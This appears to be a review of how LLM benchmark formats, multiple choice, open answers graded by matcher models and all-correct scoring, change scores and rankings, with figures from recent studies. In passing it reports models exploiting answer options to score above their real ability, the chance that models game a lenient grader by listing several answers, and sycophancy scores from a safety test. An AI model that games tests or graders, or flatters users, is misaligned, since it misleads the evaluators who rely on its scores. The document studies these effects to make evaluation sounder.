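A_MC is the model's accuracy when it sees the question and options together, and A_FT is its accuracy with the question only. E is A_MC minus the score that the guessing formula predicts for someone who knows a share A_FT of the answers and guesses among the k options on the rest. Suppose a model gets 50% right without options and 90% with four options. Guessing would raise 50% to 62.5%, so E is 27.5 percentage points.

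Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with answer options than without them, and the reasoning models among them gained even more. Nearly every model scored higher than it would have by guessing. Picking the option nearest to their own answer explained only part of the models' improvement. When a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, it had picked the option nearest to its own wrong answer about 23% of the time. For two of the smaller, non-reasoning Gemma 3 models, the figure was above 80%.

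The size of these gains is less certain. Raman and colleagues graded open answers with a program that compares numbers and formulas. They removed questions whose reference answers it couldn't handle, but the program could still have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. Some questions may also have been ambiguous without their options. Both problems would lower the open scores and make exploitation look larger.

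The measure also has a ceiling. OpenAI's o3 answered 77% of the questions correctly without options. With four options, guessing on the rest would raise that to 83%, so E could not exceed 17 points even if o3 got everything right. For a model that answered 50% correctly without options, E could reach 37.5 points. A low value for a strong model may therefore only mean that it had little room to improve.

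Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good guide to open-answer performance if models reason only before they see the options. The two-step presentation enforces this by asking for a single letter at the second step. Most reasoning models can't comply because they always reason before they answer, so they reason again with the options in view. When the researchers switched off reasoning for the second step in Qwen3 models, which allow this, those models lost more of their multiple-choice advantage than any non-reasoning model did, even after a correction for what the options alone gave away.

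Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested AI agents that search through videos for evidence. They showed the agents the answer options at the start, halfway through the search, or only when the final answer was due. For three agents on six benchmarks, showing the options only at the end changed the usual multiple-choice score by at most 3.4 points. On one benchmark of everyday videos, an agent called Gaia scored 85.5% whether it saw the options at the start or only at the end, but about 55% when it had to write its own answer. The options evidently helped the agents much more with the final choice than with the search.

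Hiding the options until the last step keeps them from influencing the search, but the agents could still rule options out or pick the closest one, which they couldn't do on an open-ended test. A correct choice therefore doesn't show that an agent had found the answer before it saw the options.

### "None of the above"

One way to stop a model from finding the right answer by elimination is to remove that answer from some questions. Raman and colleagues replaced the right answer with "No other option is correct" in one of every k questions and replaced a wrong option with it in the rest. They used this wording instead of "none of the above" because they shuffled the options.

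When the question was hidden, this change cut the reasoning models' lead over the other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models picked the new option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggests that they often assumed the task was a trick question.

The models did better when they were given the question. A version of DeepSeek R1 with 70 billion parameters wrongly picked "none of the above" only 6% of the time when the right answer was listed. But when the right answer was missing, it picked "none of the above" only 58% of the time. Reasoning models that worked on the question first and then saw a list with "none of the above" scored 2 to 15 points lower than with ordinary options. This supports the view that they rely on finding the right answer in the list.

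However, "none of the above" can also reward mistakes. If it replaces the correct answer, 5, in the cubic equation example, a model that calculates 5.07 finds no match, picks "none of the above" and gets the point. To find out whether the model can solve the equation, a tester still has to ask for the solution.

Making the wrong options harder does not reliably fix the problem either. Most models did worse at picking answers from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but two Mistral models did better. After a correction for the number of options, reasoning models still did better at this task on MMLU-Pro than the other models did on MMLU.

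The 2026 conference version of the study, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, also reports that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about its actual mistake. Birenbaum and Tatsuoka had a similar problem when they tried to use pupils' multiple-choice answers to identify the faulty methods behind them.

### Is success without the question a fault?

Balepur and colleagues argue that picking the right answer from the options alone can take real knowledge. When 12 models saw only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a test of school science. The researchers read 180 of the models' written chains of reasoning on ARC and sorted the strategies into five types: recalling facts, eliminating false statements, spotting patterns among the options, guessing the missing question, and using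 superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looks like the messiest number.

Shown only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model reasoned that the question probably asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. On ARC, when models guessed the question first, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they then picked the right answer and 9% of the time if they picked a wrong one. Superficial cues were more common in failures than in successes on ARC, though not clearly so on MMLU.

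This is decent evidence that options-only accuracy is a poor measure of how flawed a benchmark is. It is weaker evidence of how models choose answers, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers did check, for example, that the reasoning fitted the chosen answer and that it mentioned clues they had planted. They also can't rule out that models had seen some of the questions in training.

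Whether the strategy is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A model that infers the question about renewable resources and knows that trees are renewable has the knowledge being tested, but finding x = 5 by trying the options doesn't show that a model can solve cubic equations. Options-only success is less worrying in a test of factual knowledge than in a test of calculation. Even with factual questions, though, the model loses these clues when a user asks without giving options.

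The two studies seem to disagree about how much reasoning helps models answer from the options alone, but they made different comparisons. Raman and colleagues compared different kinds of model and found that reasoning models did much better than other models. Both groups reasoned in writing before they chose, so other differences between them, such as newer training methods, may explain part of the gap. Balepur and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the same models. Reasoning significantly improved options-only accuracy in just 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when the model could see the question. Longer reasoning helped only slightly.

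### Letters and positions

Some models also prefer certain letters or positions, regardless of the options' content. If the answer key is balanced and a model falls back on this preference only when it doesn't know the answer, always picking A on those questions scores the same on average as guessing at random. This changes if the key favours some letters, or if the preference overrides what the model knows.

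In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues tested how much this matters, using eleven open models of the time on MMLU. In one experiment they moved the right answer to the same position in every question. These are the scores of three of the models:

| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
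| Llama2-7b-chat | 46.4% | 30.8% | 69.4% | 50.1% | 28.2% |
| Yi-34b | 73.4% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 73.9% |

When the correct answer was always B, Llama2-7b-chat rose from tenth to second. When it was always A, Llama2-7b rose from last to first, although it led Yi-34b by only 0.2 points. No real test puts every correct answer under the same letter, so these shifts show how strongly the models favored certain letters but don't measure the error in the published ranking.

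Shuffling the options is a more realistic change. When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled them in three MMLU subjects, five of the eleven models changed rank, and Yi-6b fell from third to ninth. But those subjects have only about 300 questions in total, and several models were within a few points of each other, so luck probably contributed. Small changes to the wording of the prompt hardly affected the rankings. The researchers recommend showing the options but comparing the probabilities the model gives to each option's full text, rather than to its letter. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

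A much larger analysis suggests that answer habits can also matter on an unaltered test. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On one yes-or-no task, a model called BgGPT correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, had the opposite results. Both scored about 50%, but those scores don't measure how well either model can reason.

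Luo and colleagues extended an item response model to estimate such tendencies:

log-odds of success = model's overall level + question's easiness − distance + answer effect

The distance is small when a question suits a particular model. The answer effect shows whether the model does better or worse when the right answer is, for example, "Yes" or "B". A small Phi-3 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 differed by only 14 right answers in total. When the researchers left the answer effects out of the fitted scores, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. Half of all models moved at least 61 places.

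The new ranking may not be closer to the models' true abilities. An answer effect can reflect a habit or the content of the questions that share an answer, or both. The method gives each of 41 answer categories equal weight when it sets the average effect to zero. Seventeen of these categories are numerical answers to counting questions, which make up only 250 of the 5,761 questions. DeepSeek did especially well on counting questions, so part of its rise may come from this weighting.

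In a separate test of 17 models, rankings based on letters agreed closely with rankings based on the text of the options (ρ = 0.98), but removing the estimated letter effects lowered the agreement to 0.88. Running each question with several option orders is safer than removing estimated effects, because the tester can observe the effects directly.

### Which models multiple choice favours

Answer options sometimes raise scores without changing the ranking much. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 questions about the news. Their average accuracy was 87% with five options and about 70% without options, but the same chatbots did better in both formats.

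Answer options raised scores less evenly on calculation problems. In Ran and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 88.1% with options and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1%, but when both had to compute the answer, DeepSeek-V4-flash fell behind, 43.3% to 49.6%. Both gaps would be more than two standard errors wide if all 670 problems were independent. But the problems come from only 67 templates, 19 of which the researchers flagged as defective. Having to write a program may also have affected the two models differently. The change in ranking is therefore only suggestive. The drop of at least 30 points for both models without options is much harder to explain by chance.

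Multiple choice favours models that are better at checking an answer than at finding one. In Raman and colleagues' tests, these were mainly reasoning models, and the three with the highest exploitation scores had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so small ones appeared close to o3, although o3 did much better than them without options. The format is least favourable to the strongest models, whose lead shrinks near the ceiling, and to weak models that can't reliably match an answer to its letter.

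## Open answers: how rankings change and how grading errs

Without answer options, a model can't rule out wrong answers, try each option or lose points by mixing up letters. But open answers are harder to grade than letters, which a program can check almost without error. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and any grader will sometimes misjudge one. These errors can also change a ranking.

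### How answer matching works

In some subjects a program can still grade open answers. It can work out that 10/12 equals 5/6, but it can't reliably tell that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same. People can, but they are too slow and expensive for tests with thousands of questions and dozens of models. In answer matching, a second language model does the grading. With the method that Chandak and colleagues use, the fraction question would go like this:

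1. The tester asks the model "What is 1/2 + 1/3?" without options.
2. The model reasons as it likes and puts its final answer, say "ten twelfths", between two tags. Only this final answer goes on to grading.
3. The tester gives the second model, the matcher, the question, the reference answer 5/6 and the final answer. The prompt tells it to decide only whether the two answers match, not whether the answer is correct.
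4. The matcher returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model's score is the share of 1s.

For borderline cases, the prompt also requires an answer to contain at least as much information as the reference. If the reference is "dog", "Labrador" matches but "animal" does not. Numbers must differ from the reference by less than 1%.

A judge without a reference is given only the question and the answer. To grade "ten twelfths", it has to add the fractions itself, and a judge that adds numerators and denominators separately would accept 2/5. A matcher only has to recognize that ten twelfths equals the reference answer, 5/6, so it can grade answers to questions it couldn't solve.

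Matching an answer to a reference is not always easier than judging it directly. If a question asks for a prime number greater than 100 and the reference is 101, a matcher should reject 103, although a judge could easily check that it is prime. Chandak and colleagues restrict their method to questions with one correct answer. They consider it unsuitable for tasks such as translation, summaries, proofs and programming, where a tester can use a rubric or run the code instead.

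Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, at least for the 17 models tested. The models wrote longer replies when they saw options, because they often solved the problem first and then started again if their result wasn't listed. Running the matcher added little to the total cost.

### Measuring agreement

To test a grader, one compares its grades with correct ones, but the percentage of matching grades can mislead. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the correct grades 70% of the time. Scott's pi (π) corrects for this:

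π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

Pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, m is the average of the shares they accept, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the grader that accepts everything, m is 0.85 and Pₑ is 0.745, so π is −0.18. Cohen's kappa, a better-known measure, would be 0 because it treats a grader's leniency as part of chance agreement, whereas Scott's pi penalises it.

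Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of scoring one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the hardest problems in MATH. A rule-based program supplied the correct grades for the model's open answers.

| Way of scoring | Agreement with the correct grades (π) |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek v3 without a reference | 0.72 |
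| Multiple choice, each option shown separately for a true-or-false verdict | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option's text after the question | 0.07 |

The same large model did much worse as a judge than the small one did as a matcher. This is strong evidence that having a reference answer matters more than the grader's size, at least in mathematics.

The low figures for the multiple-choice methods overstate their faults. In the first three rows, the graders assess the same answers as the program. In the others, the model answers the questions again in another format, so π also reflects real differences in what it can do in that format. Suppose a model solves 52% of problems without options and, with options, solves those and another 28%. It still gets credit for every problem it can solve without options, yet π is only 0.38. If options raised every model's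 score equally, the ranking would not change.

Two methods can also give similar averages but disagree on individual problems. Separate verdicts on each option gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but a π of 0.43 means that the two methods often credited it with solving different problems.

People had to grade the questions with answers in words. Chandak and colleagues collected four models' answers, 800 to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA Diamond questions, and two of the researchers independently graded each set. The graders could use web searches and calculators, and spent about one minute per question on MMLU-Pro and five on GPQA Diamond, where each question came with four answers. The researchers reported agreement for the questions that both graders considered specific enough and thought had only one correct answer, which were 493 from MMLU-Pro and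 126 from GPQA Diamond.

On these questions, recent large matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Judges that weren't given a reference answer did worse. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini acted as judges, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. The matcher has to be fairly recent, since Llama 2 7B Chat, from July 2023, agreed with people only about as well as multiple-choice scores did.

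The human graders also compared answers with the reference, because the questions covered too many fields for them to check each answer from scratch. The study is therefore good evidence that models can match answers to a reference as well as people can, but it can't show how often the reference itself is wrong.

### How grading errors can swap two models

High overall agreement doesn't guarantee the right order, because a grader's errors can favour one model's style. Let t be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, r the share of its right answers that the grader rejects, and a the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. The model's expected score is

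score = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × a

Suppose model A writes short answers, while model B tends to mention several possibilities when it is unsure. The grader often accepts B's wrong responses because the right answer appears somewhere in the text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (t) | 70% | 67% |
| Right answers that the grader rejects (r) | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong answers that the grader accepts (a) | 2% | 15% |
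| Expected score | 69.2% | 70.6% |

B ranks higher, and more questions would only make this wrong order more certain. Yet the grader marks 96% of all answers correctly, and its π is 0.90.

Grading errors can change the gap between two models by at most the sum of their error rates, which happens when every error favours the same model. If about half of the answers are right, a π of 0.97 corresponds to errors on about 1.5% of answers. If this rate holds for both models, grading errors alone can't explain a gap of more than 3 points. A judge with a π of 0.72 gets about 14% of the answers wrong, so even a gap of 25 points could in principle come entirely from grading errors.

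A tester who knows a model's r and a can solve the formula for t:

t = (score − a) / (1 − r − a)

For B, the formula gives (0.706 − 0.15)/0.83 = 0.67, its true accuracy. When r = 0 and a = 1/k, the formula is the correction for guessing among k options. Unlike 1/k, a can differ between models, so correcting for grading errors can change their order. The tester has to estimate the rates by having people regrade a sample of each model's answers, because one average over all models would hide these differences.

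Some evidence suggests that real matchers don't have large biases of this kind. Chandak and colleagues ranked their 17 models with DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B as matchers. None of the differences between the rankings was statistically significant, and they saw no sign that a matcher favoured models from its own family, as judges without a reference are known to do. However, three matchers can share a weakness, and the study didn't test models that try to exploit the grader. The matching prompt allows an answer to contain "additional possible correct answers", which could encourage lists like B's. The researchers suggest also reporting results from a test that is harder to manipulate, such as multiple choice, to help identify models that excel only under a matcher and should be treated with suspicion.

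### Seventeen models with and without options

The comparison of 17 models used the questions that passed the human check, so both formats covered the same material. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up in the rankings when they had to write their own answers. Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell most clearly on GPQA Diamond.

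Chandak and colleagues report that several of the changes in rank are statistically significant, using a method that groups models whose scores don't clearly differ. The evidence from MMLU-Pro is probably stronger because it has 493 questions, compared with 126 for GPQA Diamond. For a score of 60%, that gives a standard error of 2.2 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.4 on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose did so because their developers had optimised them for chat, while some open-weight models owed their reputation to multiple-choice benchmarks. This is plausible, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the results, and it is based on only a few models.

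Removing the options also left more room for top scores to rise. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best of the 17 models scored about 60%. The highest multiple-choice score has since risen above 95%, so newer models probably score higher without the options too, which leaves less room for improvement.

The same ceiling effect appears within a single family of models, Qwen. With answer options, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already looked close to the top on MMLU-Pro and MATH, which left little room for larger ones to do better. Without options, even those with 32 billion parameters reached only about 60%.

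### Small models that do better without options

In these results, open answers are harder than multiple choice. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, found the opposite for small models on medical questions. They tested eleven models on questions from three medical benchmarks, each with four options, and on open versions of the same questions. These are the average scores:

| Model | With options | Open | Change |
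|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 85.8% | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 84.6% | −4.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.1% | 83.3% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 79.9% | −2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.3% | 78.6% | −3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.6% | 70.6% | +5.0 |
| Med42 8B | 65.4% | 72.0% | +6.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.6% | 69.9% | +5.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.2% | 73.1% | +8.9 |
| MediPhi 3.8B | 62.6% | 72.1% | +9.5 |
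| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 67.5% | +11.9 |

All five large models lost points without answer options, and all six small ones gained. Spearman's rho between the rankings with and without options is 0.85. The large models kept their order, while Phi-3.5-mini and MediPhi each moved up three places among the small ones. Many of the gaps between small models are only one to three points, so some of these moves may be due to chance. The drop in the distance between first and last place, from 35 points to 18, is clearer.

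Guessing should have raised the small models' scores when they were given options. If Llama 3 8B knew 70.6% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, it would score 78%, but it scored 65.6%. All six small models did even worse when they had to write out the text of the chosen option instead of its letter, so trouble with letters doesn't seem to be the reason. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that the wrong options mislead small models.

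Generous grading may also have contributed. The first grader, Qwen3-32B, saw the four options and matched each open answer to one of them or to none. An imprecise answer could then earn the point because it resembled the right option more than the other three, which would help weak models most. A second model checked the unmatched answers and could accept them as valid. People agreed with 95.5% of 300 decisions by the first grader. A medical expert considered 81% of 200 decisions by the second model fully correct, but at most a tenth of the answers reached it.

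These error rates look too low to explain gains of 5 to 12 points. But people who also see the options may make the same lenient errors as the matcher, so their agreement with it doesn't rule out inflated gains. The small models' gains hold under this way of grading, though a matcher given only the reference answer might produce smaller ones.

### Questions about images

Format affected rankings much more in a comparison of seven models that answer questions about images. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, removed the answer options from three benchmarks and had a language model grade the open answers. Kendall's τ between the multiple-choice and open-answer rankings was 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. If no models tied, about five in six pairs of models kept their order on V\*Bench,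 and only slightly more than half did on A-OKVQA.

These figures are imprecise because they cover only seven models. If two rankings of seven models were unrelated, τ would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.32. The result for A-OKVQA is therefore compatible with no relation, and the difference between 0.52 and 0.67 means little.

The multiple-choice rankings were themselves unstable. Rosenthal and colleagues tried 48 ways of writing the options, which differed only in labels and punctuation, such as "A." or "(a)". On A-OKVQA, one such change raised the model LLaVA-OV's accuracy by nearly 50 points and moved it from second-last to first place. This happens partly because some models' software merges a bracket and a letter into a single token, so the model never receives the letter on its own. Three of the seven models scored 41 to 65 points lower with A-OKVQA's standard layout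 than with a layout that had worked well for them on another benchmark.

The low τ on A-OKVQA may therefore reflect failures to handle labels more than a difference between choosing and producing an answer. This explanation fits the other two benchmarks less well, because HRBench-4K had the most stable multiple-choice rankings but not the highest τ. Grading could also have affected the results, since the researchers didn't systematically validate their grader, which came from the same family as some of the tested models.

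### A change of first place in a safety test

*Safety Under Scaffolding* compared five models on matched questions from several safety benchmarks. One benchmark tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses. Its scores show how often the models resisted.

| Model | With options | Open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
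| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points with answer options and trails it by 15 points without them. The test had only 70 questions. If each is counted once, both leads are slightly less than two standard errors, but the 30-point difference between the models' gains from having options is about 2.6 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

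It is harder to say whether the format or the grading caused the swap, because a program read the chosen option in the multiple-choice format, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the written answers. Some models may be more likely to choose the flattering answer when they see it spelled out, or the judge may accept answers that are only politely evasive. Average answer length doesn't explain the result, since answers that the judge counted as sycophantic were about as long as the others.

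### What conversion loses

Many multiple-choice questions don't make clear what kind of answer is expected unless the reader sees the options. Chandak and colleagues used a model to screen the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, and it kept 5,500. People then checked 800 of those, and 493 passed. At that rate, the two steps together would keep about 28% of the benchmark. The share of questions on law, psychology and history fell, so a model that is better at physics than at law can rise in the ranking because of the selection alone, unless the multiple-choice and open-answer rankings use the same questions.

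Keeping the vague questions creates a false ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, 72 of the 198 questions failed the human check. If no model could match the reference answer on any of them, even a perfect model would score only 64%, and every gap between models' scores would shrink by more than a third.

Chandak and colleagues argue that such questions matter less for rankings because they act as noise. But models may differ in how often they guess what the question's author meant. Without options, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B fell considerably on the full MMLU-Pro but not on the selected questions.

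One MMLU-Pro question shows how easily a model can answer a different question from the intended one. It asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is 0, which counts the surroundings as well as the gas. Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K, the correct change for the gas alone. The model could have noticed its mistake in the multiple-choice version, because 2.89 was not among the ten options, but it chose the nearest one, 3.2, and so was wrong in both the open and multiple-choice formats.

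Rewording can make some multiple-choice questions answerable without their options. For the medical benchmarks, GPT-4.1 reworded the final sentence of each question and discarded the questions it classified as impossible to convert. It kept 1,259 of the 1,273 questions from MedQA, which come from the American medical licensing exam. By contrast, the physicians in Mee and colleagues' experiment rejected 29 of 100 licensing questions as too ambiguous without options. Rewording may explain part of the difference, but GPT-4.1 was probably also less strict than the physicians.

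A few badly converted questions can make a format effect look larger than it is. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, five models answering directly scored 8.8 points lower on 50 MMLU questions when the answer options were removed. Three of the questions still referred to the missing options. Without those three, the gap was 6.0 points.

Sometimes no wording of an open question works well. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) contains 384 inconsistencies that reviewers found in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. The researchers ask models, "What is the inconsistency in these parts of a scientific paper?" As an open question, this is vague, because a model might point out a real problem other than the one in the reference answer. But when the researchers tried more specific questions, the wording gave away the inconsistency.

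The researchers kept the multiple-choice format but converted the options from sentences into short entries with a fixed structure. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy without seeing any of the paper then fell from 57.6% to 34.0%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Removing clues to the right answer from the options can therefore be an alternative to open answers, although some clues remained in this case.

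### Hedges and refusals

A matcher normally gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. It also gives zero to a model that asks for missing information, even if the question really is incomplete. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, some MMLU questions earned a point with options, but without them the model asked for missing information and got no point. With open answers, a cautious model can therefore rank below a bolder one with the same knowledge, if the bolder one often guesses right. Multiple choice hides this difference in style because every model has to pick an option.

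Cautious answers score well on other tests. BBQ, a test of social bias, consists of questions about short scenes. For 32 of the 60 questions in the study, the right answer was that the text doesn't give enough information. The judge's rules counted expressions of uncertainty as safe. A model that habitually hedges would therefore do well on BBQ and badly on MMLU, in the same study with the same judge.

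Graders also disagree about what counts as a refusal. In another part of the study, GPT-5.2 regraded 50 answers from each of four benchmarks. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, Cohen's kappa between its grades and the originals ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. The fourth, originally judged by Gemini 3 Flash, tests whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Kappa there was only 0.49. Replacing the study's judge with a program that looks for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

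### Open answers with a ceiling of their own

The same BBQ questions show that open answers can be the easier format and lose differences between models at the top.

| Model | With options | Open |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 99.2% |

The gap between the best and worst model is 6.7 points with options and 2.5 points without them. Each model answered 60 questions twice, and the judge found fault with only zero to three of its 120 open answers, so the open format can hardly rank these models. GPT-5.2 is clearly last when given options, with 12 errors, but ties with Mistral at one error each when answering without them.

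The gap was even wider on the 28 questions where the text does contain the answer. The models scored 99.3% on these without options and 91.1% with them, so the judge's acceptance of uncertainty is not the main reason for the gap. A language model audited 30 open answers and found no case where the judge had been too lenient. That sample is too small to rule out occasional errors, and with scores this close to the ceiling, even two or three errors would be enough to change the ranking.

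## The hardest formats: selecting every correct answer and getting whole sets right

Testers can also make multiple choice harder by keeping the options but requiring several right answers at once. This lowers the chance floor more than any other change to a multiple-choice test. It also pushes weak test-takers' scores towards zero and can reverse a ranking.

### How low the chance floor can go

A blind guess on a true-or-false statement is right half the time. If a question has n statements and test-takers earn the point only by getting all n right, blind guessing succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. In other formats, the small chances of guessing each part correctly multiply in the same way.

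| What must be right | Chance for a blind guesser |
|---|---|
| One four-option question | 1 in 4 |
| Four true-or-false statements | 1 in 16 |
| One four-option question in all four rotations of its options | 1 in 256 |
| Ten true-or-false statements | 1 in 1,024 |
| Five separate four-option questions | 1 in 1,024 |
| Five four-option questions with all options in one list | 1 in 1,860,480 |

A multiple-response question with four options amounts to four true-or-false statements, because the pupil decides whether to select each option. A hint about the number of correct options raises the floor. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of select-all questions, tells models that every question has at least two correct answers. With four options, this leaves 11 possible selections instead of 16.

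The rotation method, called CircularEval, asks each four-option question four times, so that each option appears once in each position. The model gets the point only if it is right every time, and it has to give four times as many answers. With 200 ordinary four-option questions, the two models that know 20% and 30% of the answers are ranked in the wrong order in about 6.5% of runs. With rotation, they score 20.3% and 30.3% on average, and the order is wrong in only about 1% of runs, as with open answers.

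The figure of 1 in 256 assumes that a model makes a new random guess in each rotation. A model that always picks A is right in exactly one rotation, so it scores zero. But rotation doesn't remove clues in the options themselves. A model that always picks the most plausible-looking option will pick the same one in every rotation, so it succeeds as often as it would with a single order. In Ovcharov's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes found the right answer in every order without seeing the question.

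### When one mistake spoils the whole answer

Suppose two models answer questions with four true-or-false statements each. Model A gets each statement right 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. Model B gets all four statements right on 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. B gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 80% of the statements right, so A ranks higher if each correct answer earns a mark.

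Under all-correct scoring, B leads. A gets all four statements right on 0.85⁴ = 52% of questions, and B on 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/16 = 62.5%. The difference grows with the number of statements:

| Statements per question | Model A, all right | Model B, all right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 80% |
| 2 | 72% | 70% |
| 4 | 52% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% |

A's mistakes are spread over many questions, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. B's mistakes are concentrated in fewer questions, and further mistakes in a question already marked wrong don't lower its score. This is another form of the uneven-profile reversal between the specialist and the generalist. With four statements per question, B gets fewer statements right than A but more whole questions right whenever it knows between 49% and 70% of the questions.

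On a test of 200 such questions, each model leads by about two standard errors under the rule that favors it, and more questions would make both leads clearer. The statements and the models' answers are the same under both rules, so difficulty can't explain the reversal. A tester can look for such reversals by marking one set of answers under both rules.

All-correct scoring also spreads out scores near the ceiling. Suppose two models judge 97% and 99% of statements correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they get 74% and 90% of ten-statement questions fully right. This wider gap is no more reliable than the two-point gap. With 100 such questions, both are about 3.2 standard errors wide.

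Partial credit is the usual alternative, and its weakness is a high floor. In the question about which of five options equal 1/2 + 1/3, three options are correct. A pupil who ticks all five earns 60% if each option is worth a mark. *SATA-BENCH* reports exact matches alongside the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correct options selected by the number of options that are selected, correct or both. That also gives 60%. The F1 score combines precision, the share of selected options that are correct (3/5), with recall, the share of correct options selected (all of them):

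F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 1.6 = 0.75

The pupil who ticks everything therefore earns between 60% and 75% under these rules and nothing under all-correct scoring.

### Answer pooling

Writing new multiple-response questions takes work. Answer pooling, the method that made Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-120b change places on QuALITY, gets a harder test out of existing questions. Eltahir and colleagues proceed as follows:

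1. They form a group of N questions about the same passage, image or video. If the benchmark has none, they group questions on the same topic.
2. They put all the options of the group into one shuffled list and merge identical ones. Five four-option questions give a list of up to 20.
3. The model assigns one option to each question and may use each option only once.
4. The program counts how many questions are right, which gives the accuracy, and how many groups are entirely right, which gives the all-correct rate. It compares both with ordinary multiple choice on the same questions.

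If a group has N questions and the list has M options, a blind guesser gets the whole group right with probability (M − N)!/M!. For five questions and 20 options, this is 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about 5 in 10 million. For a single question, the floor falls from 25% with four options to 5% with 20.

Two fraction questions show why pooling does more than lower the floor. The first is 1/2 + 1/3, with the options 2/5, 5/6, 1/6 and 2/6. The second is 3/4 + 1/5, with the options 4/9, 19/20, 3/20 and 4/20. A pupil who can't add fractions but sees that both sums are more than a half gets both questions right when they come separately. When the options are pooled into one list, both 5/6 and 19/20 are more than a half, so this pupil has to guess which belongs to which question and gets both wrong half the time, while a pupil who can add fractions still gets both right.

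Eltahir and colleagues use the term "elimination credit" for the accuracy that a model loses through pooling. The first pupil's credit is 50 points and the second's is zero. The idea only works if no other option in the list also answers the question. On QuALITY, the researchers had three models look for such options, and at least two of the models named one for 113 of 1,500 questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 52% of all groups entirely right. It got 56% right among the groups that contained none of those 113 questions, which were 72% of the total. Ambiguity therefore explains a small part of the loss.

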